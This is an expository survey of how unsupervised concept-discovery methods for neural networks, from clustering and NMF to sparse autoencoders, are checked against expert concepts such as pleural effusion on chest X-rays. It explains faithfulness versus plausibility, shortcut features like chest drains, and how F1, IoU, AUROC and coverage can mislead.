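# Whether unsupervised concept explanations of neural networks recover known expert concepts, and what that shows about faithfulness

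## Concepts, explanations and faithfulness

A concept-based explanation describes how a trained neural network reaches its outputs in terms of categories that people recognise, such as stripes in a photograph of a zebra or fluid around a lung on an X-ray. Some methods for producing these explanations start from categories that people choose. Unsupervised methods instead search the network's internal activity for recurring patterns and use them as candidate categories. When one of these patterns corresponds to a category that specialists already use, researchers often say that the method has "recovered" the concept and take this as a sign that the explanation is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on what "recovered" means.

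Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid in the space around the lung, is a convenient example. Radiologists defined it long before anyone trained a network on X-rays, public chest X-ray datasets include labels for it, and many networks that analyze chest X-rays have a separate output for it.

### Activations and directions

A network that classifies images has a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list that a layer produces for an image is the image's activation at that layer. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks to find pleural effusion and four other conditions on chest X-rays. In these networks, the last activation before the classification step has 1,024 numbers.

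*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits the network in two at the layer of interest. The lower part, h, turns an image x into an activation a = h(x). The upper part, g, turns the activation into the output, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). A concept-based explanation describes what g does with a.

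An activation a, made up of 1,024 numbers, is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. If X-rays with effusion tend to lie further along some direction in that space than X-rays without it, the direction corresponds to the concept of effusion. The direction is also a list of 1,024 numbers, v, and the strength of the concept in an image is the dot product a · v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The concept can be spread over hundreds of entries, so no single entry has to stand for it. A given concept may not have a direction at all. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the existence of such directions as a common assumption of the field.

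### Concepts that people supply

The best-known supervised method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To apply it to effusion, an analyst collects X-rays that show effusion and some random ones, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

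The second step asks whether the concept matters to the output. For each image of the class under study, TCAV computes how fast the output for class k rises as the activation moves a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇g_k(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They checked the method on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. They estimated how much each network depended on the picture and how much on the caption by testing the networks on photographs without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched that estimate.

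Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace some of the score's instability to the counting rule. An image counts in full if S(x) is barely positive and not at all if S(x) is barely negative, so a slightly different set of examples can change the score a lot. *α-TCAV* replaces the rule with a smooth function.

### Concepts that the method proposes

TCAV can only score concepts that someone supplies. If nobody collects examples of chest tubes, TCAV won't score that concept, even if the network depends heavily on it. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give this as a reason to doubt supervised explanations in general, because a fixed vocabulary may miss important parts of the computation. Labelled examples are also expensive.

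Unsupervised methods avoid both problems. They break down the activations of many images into recurring directions, for instance by clustering or with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active components. The result is a dictionary of unnamed features. Someone then has to look at the X-rays on which a feature is strongest and decide that they show, for example, effusion, or calculate how well the feature's values agree with radiologists' labels. Expert concepts enter only after the method has finished, which is why good agreement with them is impressive.

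A concept explanation, supervised or not, consists of a set of concepts and a score for how much each one matters to the output. Fel and colleagues treat extracting the concepts and estimating their importance as separate steps, and methods combine different choices for each. For an X-ray where the model's output for effusion is high, an explanation might list fluid at the base of the lung with an importance of 0.6 and a chest tube with 0.1. Comparing the explanation with expert concepts checks which concepts are listed but not whether their importance scores are right.

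### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is rather than yes-or-no judgments.

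One way to measure faithfulness is to test whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja define a surrogate, a simple function that computes an output from the concepts and their scores alone, and measure how much its output differs from the model's. A large difference shows that the explanation has left something out, but a small one is harder to interpret because different computations can give the same output. For example, if every patient with effusion in a test set also has a drainage tube, a surrogate that relies on effusion and a network that relies on tubes can agree on every image.

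That case is plausible because signs of treatment tend to accompany the disease. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), the words that ranked highest in a text classifier for the pleural effusion label included "thoracentesis" (drawing off the fluid with a needle), "tube" and "pleurx", a brand of drainage catheter. The best-documented case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors also treat with a chest drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a network scored an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) In their own test, on another model, the gap was only 0.028, although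 they found that some of the drain labels were wrong.

Suppose a network raises its effusion output whenever an X-ray shows a drainage tube, and the fluid itself has no effect on the output. An explanation that ranks "fluid around the lung" first would satisfy a radiologist but would be false, so it is plausible without being faithful. An explanation that ranks "tube" first would be faithful, even though the radiologist would find it implausible as a reason to diagnose effusion. A hospital needs the second explanation because it shows that the network will miss effusions that nobody has treated yet.

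Kim and colleagues found something close to the second case in a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The explanation contradicted the doctors' criteria but fitted the network's behaviour, since the network often graded mild cases one level too high.

Chest X-ray networks can also depend on features that no radiologist could name. Sourget and colleagues blacked out parts of the X-rays, then trained and tested networks on images with the same masking. For effusion, the AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 even with a box over the lungs, while the patient's age, sex and X-ray view together gave only 0.72. A radiology resident who looked at the images without lungs found 2 of the 35 conditions present. Some of the effusion may show outside the mask, because the fluid lies in the space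 around the lung. But networks trained on whole X-rays also did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, which is hard to explain if they used only medical information in the image.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-provided labels, because both bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do, and an explanation should work as well for the model's mistakes as for its successes. On this view, a match with radiologists' labels for effusion is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. That seems slightly too harsh. If a feature rises and falls with effusion across thousands of X-rays, that correlation is a fact about the network's activations, whether or not anyone finds it convincing, though it does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

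### Three claims inside "recovered"

To say that a method recovered pleural effusion from a network can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it means for pleural effusion | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations differ between X-rays with and without effusion | A linear probe: a simple classifier trained with labels to read effusion from the activations |
| Isolation | One feature in the dictionary, or a small group, follows effusion | Agreement between the feature's values and radiologists' labels |
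| Use | The network's output depends on that information | A deliberate change to the X-ray or the activation, and a check of what happens to the output |

Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, uses that information, and is capable of getting the property wrong. Neither list includes isolation. The closest criterion is Baker and colleagues' usable format, which they illustrate with information that a linear classifier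 can read. Isolation requires more, because the discovery method has to find the right direction without labels, and it can fail even when the network holds the information in a perfectly readable form.

The claim that a network contains information about a concept is the weakest of the three. The X-ray itself already contains all the information about effusion that the network will ever have. Networks also keep information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences from these networks with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came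 from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it dropped to around 60%.

A feature can isolate a concept without the network using that feature. Suppose a toy network has a layer with just two numbers, the first high when the X-ray shows a tube and the second high when it shows fluid, and the effusion output equals the first number. If a discovery method returned the second number as a feature, it would match the radiologists' labels very well but have no effect on the output.

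TCAV is supposed to measure whether a network uses a concept, but it can fail on the same network. Suppose that the second number is noisy and that tubes and fluid usually occur together. A classifier trained to detect effusion will then use both numbers, and its direction might be (0.6, 0.8). A step in that direction raises the first number, so the output rises at a rate of 0.6 on every image, and the TCAV score for effusion is 1, the highest possible. Repeating the training 500 times doesn't prevent this, because tubes and fluid usually occur together in every run.

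In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) produced this error in a real network. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without an artificial mark, a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on the mark and its correct importance was zero. They then tested the network on images in which the mark accompanied melanoma more and more often, up to a correlation of 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, and scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high throughout. Rane and colleagues' own method, which divides the variation in a layer among all the concepts at once, gave less than 1% in the last two layers. It also showed that the early layers encoded the mark and the later ones filtered it out, so the information claim was true only of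 the early layers.

Harding's more direct test for use is to remove the information about the property from the activation, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network does its task worse. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult, as it is when editing images. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one finding at a time to normal chest X-rays and ran the results through four existing models. In one model, adding a pleural effusion strongly changed the predictions for all the other findings they tested, including hernia and lung mass. Some of that may come from the editing, since for most findings an unintended enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the edited images. If the rest is real, the model does use effusion, as a shortcut to diagnoses it should make on other grounds. A claim that the model uses a feature therefore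 has to name an output, because a feature that matches effusion may be a good reason for some of the model's predictions and a bad reason for others.

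## How concepts are discovered without labels

Most unsupervised methods begin in the same way. An analyst runs many images, or pieces of images, through the network, records the activation of each one at a chosen layer, and stacks the activations as the rows of a table, H. The method then looks for two tables, Z and D, whose product comes as close as possible to H:

H = ZD

D is the dictionary. Each of its rows is a feature, a direction in the same space as the activations. Z holds the scores, with one row for each image and one column for each feature. Take a layer with only three numbers and a dictionary with two features, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). An X-ray with the activation (4, 3, 2) contains twice the first feature plus once the second:

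(4, 3, 2) = 2 · (2, 1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1, 2)

Its row in Z is therefore (2, 1). Suppose the first feature is strong on X-rays with fluid and the second on X-rays with a chest drain, so a radiologist calls them "effusion" and "drain".

Fel and colleagues showed that clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders all fit this formula and differ only in the restrictions they place on Z and D. These restrictions matter because many different pairs of tables can reproduce H about equally well. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses the same scheme.

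### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ACE. It takes images of a single class (50 in the paper's experiments on photographs) and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. ACE stretches every segment to the network's input size, records the resulting activation, and groups the activations by k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. It then discards segments whose activations lie far from their centre. The output for each class is a set of clusters of similar-looking segments.

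For photographs of basketball, the most important cluster surprisingly contained the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

In the formula, clustering allows only one 1 in each row of Z, with zeros elsewhere. If the two centres were (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the activation (4, 3, 2) would be assigned to the first, and the explanation would omit the drain. This is a serious restriction for X-rays, where a tube often crosses the fluid it is draining.

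The segments also cause problems. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) points out that stretching them destroys information about scale, so a sliver of fluid and a large effusion could reach the network at the same size. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues, 2023) adds that good segments are not guaranteed on medical images.

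### Non-negative matrix factorisation

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or greater. This suits most image networks, because their activations are never negative. NMF treats each activation as a sum of parts that cannot cancel each other, so it can represent both effusion and a drain in the same X-ray.

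Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, uses whole images instead of cutting them up. The late layers of an image network keep a coarse grid with a separate list of numbers for each position, and ICE uses each list as a row of H. It factorises H separately for each class, producing a set of features and, for each image, a grid of scores showing where each feature is strong. In their experiments, human participants found NMF features easier to interpret than those from clustering or PCA.

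Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced CRAFT, which applies NMF to random rectangular crops. To score a new image, CRAFT keeps D fixed and solves for the non-negative scores that best reproduce the image's activation. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential features looked like dirt and ski pants, which both appear in training photographs of people with shovels.

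CRAFT can also split a feature into narrower ones. It takes the 10% of crops on which the feature scores highest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the things they show. Fel, Picard and colleagues gave participants a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the narrower group or the original one. Machine-learning experts chose the narrower group 76% of the time and other participants 75%.

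### Singular value decomposition

Graziani and colleagues use singular value decomposition (SVD), which returns directions at right angles to each other, in order of how much the activations vary along them. The features (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) are not at right angles, so SVD cannot return them as a pair. If fluid and drains varied to the same extent across the X-rays, it would return the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). These reproduce the activation perfectly:

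(4, 3, 2) = 3 · (1, 1, 1) + 1 · (1, 0, −1)

But one direction mixes fluid and drains, and the other contrasts them.

Graziani and colleagues therefore add two steps. They first rank the directions by their effect on the output. They then cluster the images that score highest on each top direction and use the average activation of each cluster as a new feature. In a network that classifies photographs, the top direction for police vans responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. Clustering split it into one feature for the police logo and another for dog fur. They also discard very small clusters, such as those with fewer than five images. In a hospital dataset, this could remove a rare disease.

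Fel and colleagues compared PCA, a close relative of SVD, with NMF and clustering on ten classes of photographs. On a standard network, PCA had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering), but its features were the least stable. When the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, PCA's instability score was 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for clustering.

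### Subspaces and completeness

MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, allows a concept to span several directions, forming a subspace. A single direction can represent how much effusion an X-ray shows but not what the effusion looks like. MCD first expresses each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible, and groups activations that help reproduce each other into clusters. PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster. Any part of the space that the clusters don't cover forms a remainder, so every activation splits exactly into its concepts and the remainder.

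In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues considered MCD's concepts hard to understand, partly because its heatmaps follow the network's coarse grid instead of the edges of objects. Their version, HU-MCD, goes back to segments, which it gets from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects. It keeps the segments that cover at least 1% of the image and masks the area around each one inside the layers of the network being explained, instead of filling that area with grey.

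ConceptSHAP, introduced by Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, is designed to find a "complete" set of concepts, meaning that the concept scores alone are enough to recover the network's predictions. The method scores each part of an image by the dot product of its activation with each candidate concept direction, and sets low scores to zero. A small extra network turns the scores back into an activation, which then passes through the remaining layers of the original network. Training adjusts the directions and the extra network to make the predictions correct as often as possible. A second term in the objective pulls each direction towards the image patches nearest to it and pushes different directions apart.

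The result is one set of concepts for all classes. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues began with 70 directions and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. One of them, which responded to grass, was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

### Sparse autoencoders

A layer may encode more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow for this by learning a dictionary with more features than the layer has dimensions. The SAE in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), for example, has 1,024 features for a 256-dimensional layer. With so many features, an SAE can easily reproduce the activations, so it has to limit how many features it uses at a time.

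Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation a into scores z, and a decoder turns the scores into a reconstruction â:

z = σ((a − b)E)

â = zD + b

Training sets the encoder's weights E, the dictionary D and the offset b. The function σ sets some of the scores to zero. In the original version it is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises the loss

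L = ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ|z_j|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the scores' absolute values. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty also shrinks the scores of features that should be active. With the feature (2, 1, 0) and λ = 1, the best score for the activation (4, 2, 0) is 1.9, although a score of 2 would reproduce it exactly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the k largest scores for each input, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

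TopK assigns the same number of features to a normal X-ray as to one with six abnormalities. BatchTopK instead fixes the total for a whole batch, so some inputs can get more features than others. In the drug-discovery SAE, k is 64 and a batch has 512 molecules, so it keeps the 32,768 largest scores in the batch. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold so that an input's features do not depend on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK, but only infers from the two methods' similar design that their features are equally easy to interpret.

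JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any score below it to zero. Its penalty counts the active features regardless of their size, so it does not shrink their scores. But a count gives no useful gradient for training. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses the same function to select concepts for a classifier and, following earlier work, substitutes an approximate gradient.

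The table applies the three rules to a batch of two X-rays, with two features and k = 1.

| Rule | First X-ray, scores (2, 1) | Second X-ray, scores (0.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| BatchTopK | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.8 and 0.2 | (2, 1) | (0, 0.3) |

Matryoshka SAEs instead nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary must learn to reproduce the activation on its own. The first few features therefore have to be general, while later ones can add detail. Nesting doesn't limit how many features are active, so a Matryoshka SAE still needs a sparsity rule such as BatchTopK.

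### Scoring importance

Because a feature can match a concept without affecting the output, most of the methods score importance in a separate step.

To compare the scores, suppose the example layer is the last one before the output, and the effusion output is the dot product of the activation with the weights (0.5, 0, 1). For the activation (4, 3, 2), the output is 4. Each unit of the effusion feature adds 1 to the output, and each unit of the drain feature adds 2.

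| Method | Importance score | Effusion and drain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | TCAV score: share of the class's images on which a small step along the feature raises the output | 1 and 1 |
| ICE | Average rate at which the output rises along the feature | 1 and 2 |
| CRAFT | Total Sobol index: share of the output's variation that comes from randomly scaling the feature | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SVD method | Average of score times gradient, relative to other classes | Needs images from other classes |
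| MCD and HU-MCD | Amount that the concept contributes to the output | 2 and 2 |
| ConceptSHAP | Average gain in completeness from adding the concept | Needs a labelled test set |
| SAE | None | None |

ICE rates the drain as twice as important as effusion, while ACE, CRAFT and MCD rate them equally. ICE's rating is based on the network's weights, whereas MCD's is also based on how much of each feature is in this X-ray, which contains twice as much of the effusion feature as of the drain feature.

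The differences are larger when concepts interact. In an example adapted from Yeh and colleagues, a network raises an alarm if exactly one of two findings is present, and each finding is present in half of the X-rays, independently of the other. Knowing whether one finding is present does not help predict the alarm, but knowing this for both findings predicts it perfectly. ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the gain from adding a concept over every order in which the concepts could be added, and it gives each finding 0.5. A gradient-based score can miss both findings.

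SAEs have no importance score because they are trained only on activations, not on the network's output. The same is true of NMF and SVD before the extra scoring step. An analyst can add a score afterwards by changing an entry of z, passing zD through the rest of the network, and measuring how the output changes.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Klotz and colleagues list three ways in which SAE features can fail to line up with concepts.

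**Feature splitting** spreads one concept over several narrower features. For example, when a patient with an effusion stands, the fluid collects at the bottom of the lung and blunts its lower corner on the X-ray. When the patient lies down, the fluid spreads behind the lung and looks like a haze. An SAE could have one feature for each appearance. Each feature would miss many of the X-rays that radiologists label as effusion, though together they might cover them all.

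In **feature absorption**, a general feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept, and more specialised features activate instead. Suppose drains appear only in patients with effusion, and the activation is (2, 1, 0) for an untreated effusion and (2, 2, 2) for one with a drain. A dictionary with separate effusion and drain features needs two active features for the treated patient. A dictionary containing (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2) needs only one for either patient, so rewarding sparsity favours it. Its "effusion" feature does not activate when there is a drain. Someone who looked only at the X-rays that activate this feature most strongly would find an effusion in every one and would not notice that the feature misses treated patients.

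**Feature composition** merges concepts that tend to occur together. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and pleural effusion. A single feature that responds to the combination would match the labels for each finding fairly well, but it could not distinguish an effusion caused by heart failure from an enlarged heart without fluid.

### Where supervision enters

None of these methods needs examples of effusion with labels, but radiologists' categories can still influence the result.

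Labels can influence the discovered concepts most directly through the network's own training. By the last layer, a classifier has to arrange its activations to separate the classes, and Fel, Picard and colleagues describe how the activations for images of the same class gradually merge toward that layer. If the network learned from effusion labels, a method that finds an effusion direction in its last layer is partly recovering those labels. Finding a feature for drains, which nobody labelled, would be more impressive. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses "indirect supervision from the classifier". It also uses class labels directly, since its objective rewards correct predictions.

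Text paired with images also provides supervision. MedCLIP, which Pedersen and colleagues examined for shortcuts, learned from X-rays and radiologists' reports. A report that mentions "small left effusion" carries much of the same information as a label, so it can be misleading to say that such a network was trained without labels.

Labels can also determine which images go into H. ACE and ICE work on one class at a time, and Zhang and colleagues trained a separate ICE dictionary for each of 1,000 classes of photographs. If an analyst supplies only X-rays with effusion, many of the clusters are likely to show fluid. PCA can instead miss a concept that is equally strong in every image, because such a concept adds no variation. CRAFT also works class by class, but it selects images by the network's prediction instead of the human label, which keeps the network's mistakes in the sample. MCD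 lets the user choose the images, and an SAE can learn from all of them at once.

Analysts use expert knowledge again when they name the features. An analyst might compare each feature with terms from a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary of diseases and findings, and choose the closest. Unless the analyst also requires a minimum level of agreement, every feature will receive a medical name, including one that responds to the lettering in the corner of the X-ray. Schrodi and colleagues raise a related objection to methods in which a language model writes the list of concepts in advance, because using such a list means assuming that the network learned those concepts, and they use CRAFT to find the features first.

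A language model can also name features after discovery, by describing the inputs that strongly activate a feature and testing the description on new inputs. The test helps, but a model trained on medical texts is still likely to produce familiar medical terms. People don't always agree on names. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe ACE's concepts in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

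Finally, people choose how to set up the method and which concepts to show. ICE uses 10 concepts per class and ACE and CRAFT use 25, numbers that Kumar and Ahuja call arbitrary. Yeh and colleagues choose the layer by moving back from the output until they reach one that the "user is happy with", and set part of their objective according to how often they expect a concept to occur. Their main figure of animal concepts includes only those whose example patches fit closely. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the SVD method, treats directions as candidates until a person confirms that they correspond to something recognisable. Selecting concepts this way is reasonable if the goal is to find useful ones, but it makes the share of recognisable concepts look higher than it is. For example, if a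 paper on an SAE with 1,024 features shows ten that resemble radiological findings, readers can't tell how many of the other 1,014 do.

Vielhaben and colleagues argue against building a preference for recognisable concepts into the search, because it can make a network look more interpretable than it is. Grobrügge and colleagues disagree because an explanation that nobody understands is of little use. As a compromise, they use Segment Anything to divide images into pieces, then group the pieces by the original network's activations. This keeps medical labels out of the search, but it favours concepts with clear outlines, which on a chest X-ray are more likely to be ribs and tubes than a haze of fluid.

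## How a match with an expert concept is measured

Suppose radiologists have labelled 10,000 chest X-rays, and 200 show pleural effusion. A feature "fires" on an X-ray when its score is above a chosen threshold. One feature fires on 300 of the X-rays, of which 150 show effusion and 150 are false alarms. It misses the other 50 X-rays that show effusion.

Precision is the share of the firings that are correct, 150/300 = 0.5. Recall is the share of the effusions that the feature catches, 150/200 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

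F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.6

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so high precision can't make up for very low recall. The feature's accuracy, the share of X-rays it classifies correctly, is 98%, but this is misleading because a feature that never fired would also be 98% accurate.

All of these depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the AUC used for the chest-drain studies) does not, because it depends only on how often an X-ray with the finding ranks above one without it. The table compares four on-or-off features on the same 10,000 X-rays. AUROC counts a tie as half.

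| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 150 effusions and 150 other X-rays | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Fires on 150 effusions and 450 other X-rays | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Fires on 100 effusions and nothing else | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Fires on every X-ray | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Tripling the false alarms to 450 barely lowers AUROC, because that is still a small share of the 9,800 X-rays without effusion. The feature with no false alarms has the best F1 of the four but a lower AUROC than both features above it.

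### How the scores can mislead

F1 depends heavily on how common the finding is. On a balanced test set, where half of the X-rays show effusion, a feature that always fires has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than the 0.6 of the feature that caught most of the effusions among 10,000 X-rays. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier that gives every example the same score gets its best expected F1 by calling all of them positive. That F1 is close to 0 for rare labels and close to 1 for very common ones. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore impressive for a finding in 2% of the X-rays, but not for one in half of them, where a feature that always fires scores higher.

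Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics by corrupting the labels in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. For each unit they took from image and language models, they chose the concept that described it best, then either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or added as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably: F1, overlap (intersection over union), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. AUROC failed one of the tests whichever way round they computed it, mainly because of rare concepts.

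A common informal check is to look at the images on which a feature is strongest and see whether they show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only precision, as defined above, which they call recall because they treat the concept as a prediction of the feature. When they added false labels, this score did not fall for any unit. A feature that fires only on large effusions would pass the check for "effusion" and would pass equally well for "any abnormality".

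### Overlap with an annotated region

Some datasets mark where a finding is, as well as whether it is present. If a feature has a score for each position in the image, an analyst can compare the area where it fires with the marked area. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist's outline covers 40 squares of a grid and the feature fires in 20, 15 of them inside the outline, the IoU is 15/45 = 0.33. The same formula works for counts of whole images, where it ranks features in the same order as F1.

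*Network Dissection* (2017) scored every unit of an image network in this way, counting a unit as firing at the 0.5% of positions across the dataset where its activation was strongest. It accepted a match at an IoU of 0.04, which *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when about 8% of each overlaps the other.

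*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied the method to chest X-rays, using a public dataset with boxes drawn around eight findings. It computed the IoU only over images that contain the finding, so a unit could activate on any number of normal X-rays without lowering its score. Boxes also limit the score, since a feature that follows fluid exactly gets only 0.5 if the fluid fills half of its box.

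Outlines take a lot of work to produce, and many datasets have none. For datasets that mark only the centre of each concept, *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes checking whether the feature's heatmap contains that point. This takes little effort, but a heatmap that covered the whole image would always pass.

### Coverage

A dictionary's coverage is the share of the expert concepts examined that have at least one matching feature, so it depends on what counts as a match. If the best F1 scores for effusion, an enlarged heart and a hernia are 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2, coverage is two thirds with a cut-off of 0.5 and one third with a cut-off of 0.6. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) averages the best scores instead of using a cut-off. In this example, the average is 0.55.

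This measure was developed on networks trained on records of chess and Othello games, where the rules determine exactly which properties a board has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a best dictionary coverage of 0.48 for chess. Dictionaries from an untrained network with the same architecture reached 0.11, and linear probes on the trained network reached 0.98. The best dictionary therefore got a little over 40% of the way from the untrained network's score to the linear probes' score.

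*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of test "controlled rediscovery", because the researchers know the concepts but don't use them to train the SAE. They trained SAEs on one collection of photographs and scored them with labelled regions from another. An SAE with 16,384 features covered 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for PCA and 3% for k-means clustering. The SAE may have beaten PCA partly because it had many more candidates. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters, so a large number of candidates was not enough on its own. Despite their low coverage, the clusters had the highest precision on the 16 image patches where each was strongest (0.80, against 0.75 for the SAE), which again shows that the strongest examples reveal little.

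Which method looks best can depend on the score used to define a match. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studied AlphaEarth, a model that summarises each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers. The paper compared the model's features with 159 classes from existing maps and counted a class as covered if any feature reached an AUROC of 0.6. Trained sparse autoencoders covered between 111 and 146 classes, fewer than the 151 covered by the 64 raw numbers. An untrained dictionary of random directions covered 120.

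AUROC puts sparse features at a disadvantage. Benson and colleagues calculate that a feature that is usually zero must fire on at least 30% of a class's squares to reach 0.65, but their average SAE feature fires on only 1.6% of all squares. Counting each feature only for its best class would have favoured the SAEs, because the 64 raw numbers could then cover at most 64 classes.

### When one concept has several features

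Searching for the single best feature understates the match when feature splitting has occurred. Suppose one feature detects effusions in standing patients and another detects them in lying patients, and each catches half of all effusions with no false alarms. Each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, but counting effusion as present whenever either fires gives an F1 of 1. On a balanced test set, a feature that always fires also has an F1 of 0.67. Reporting precision and recall alongside F1 would distinguish it from either of the split features.

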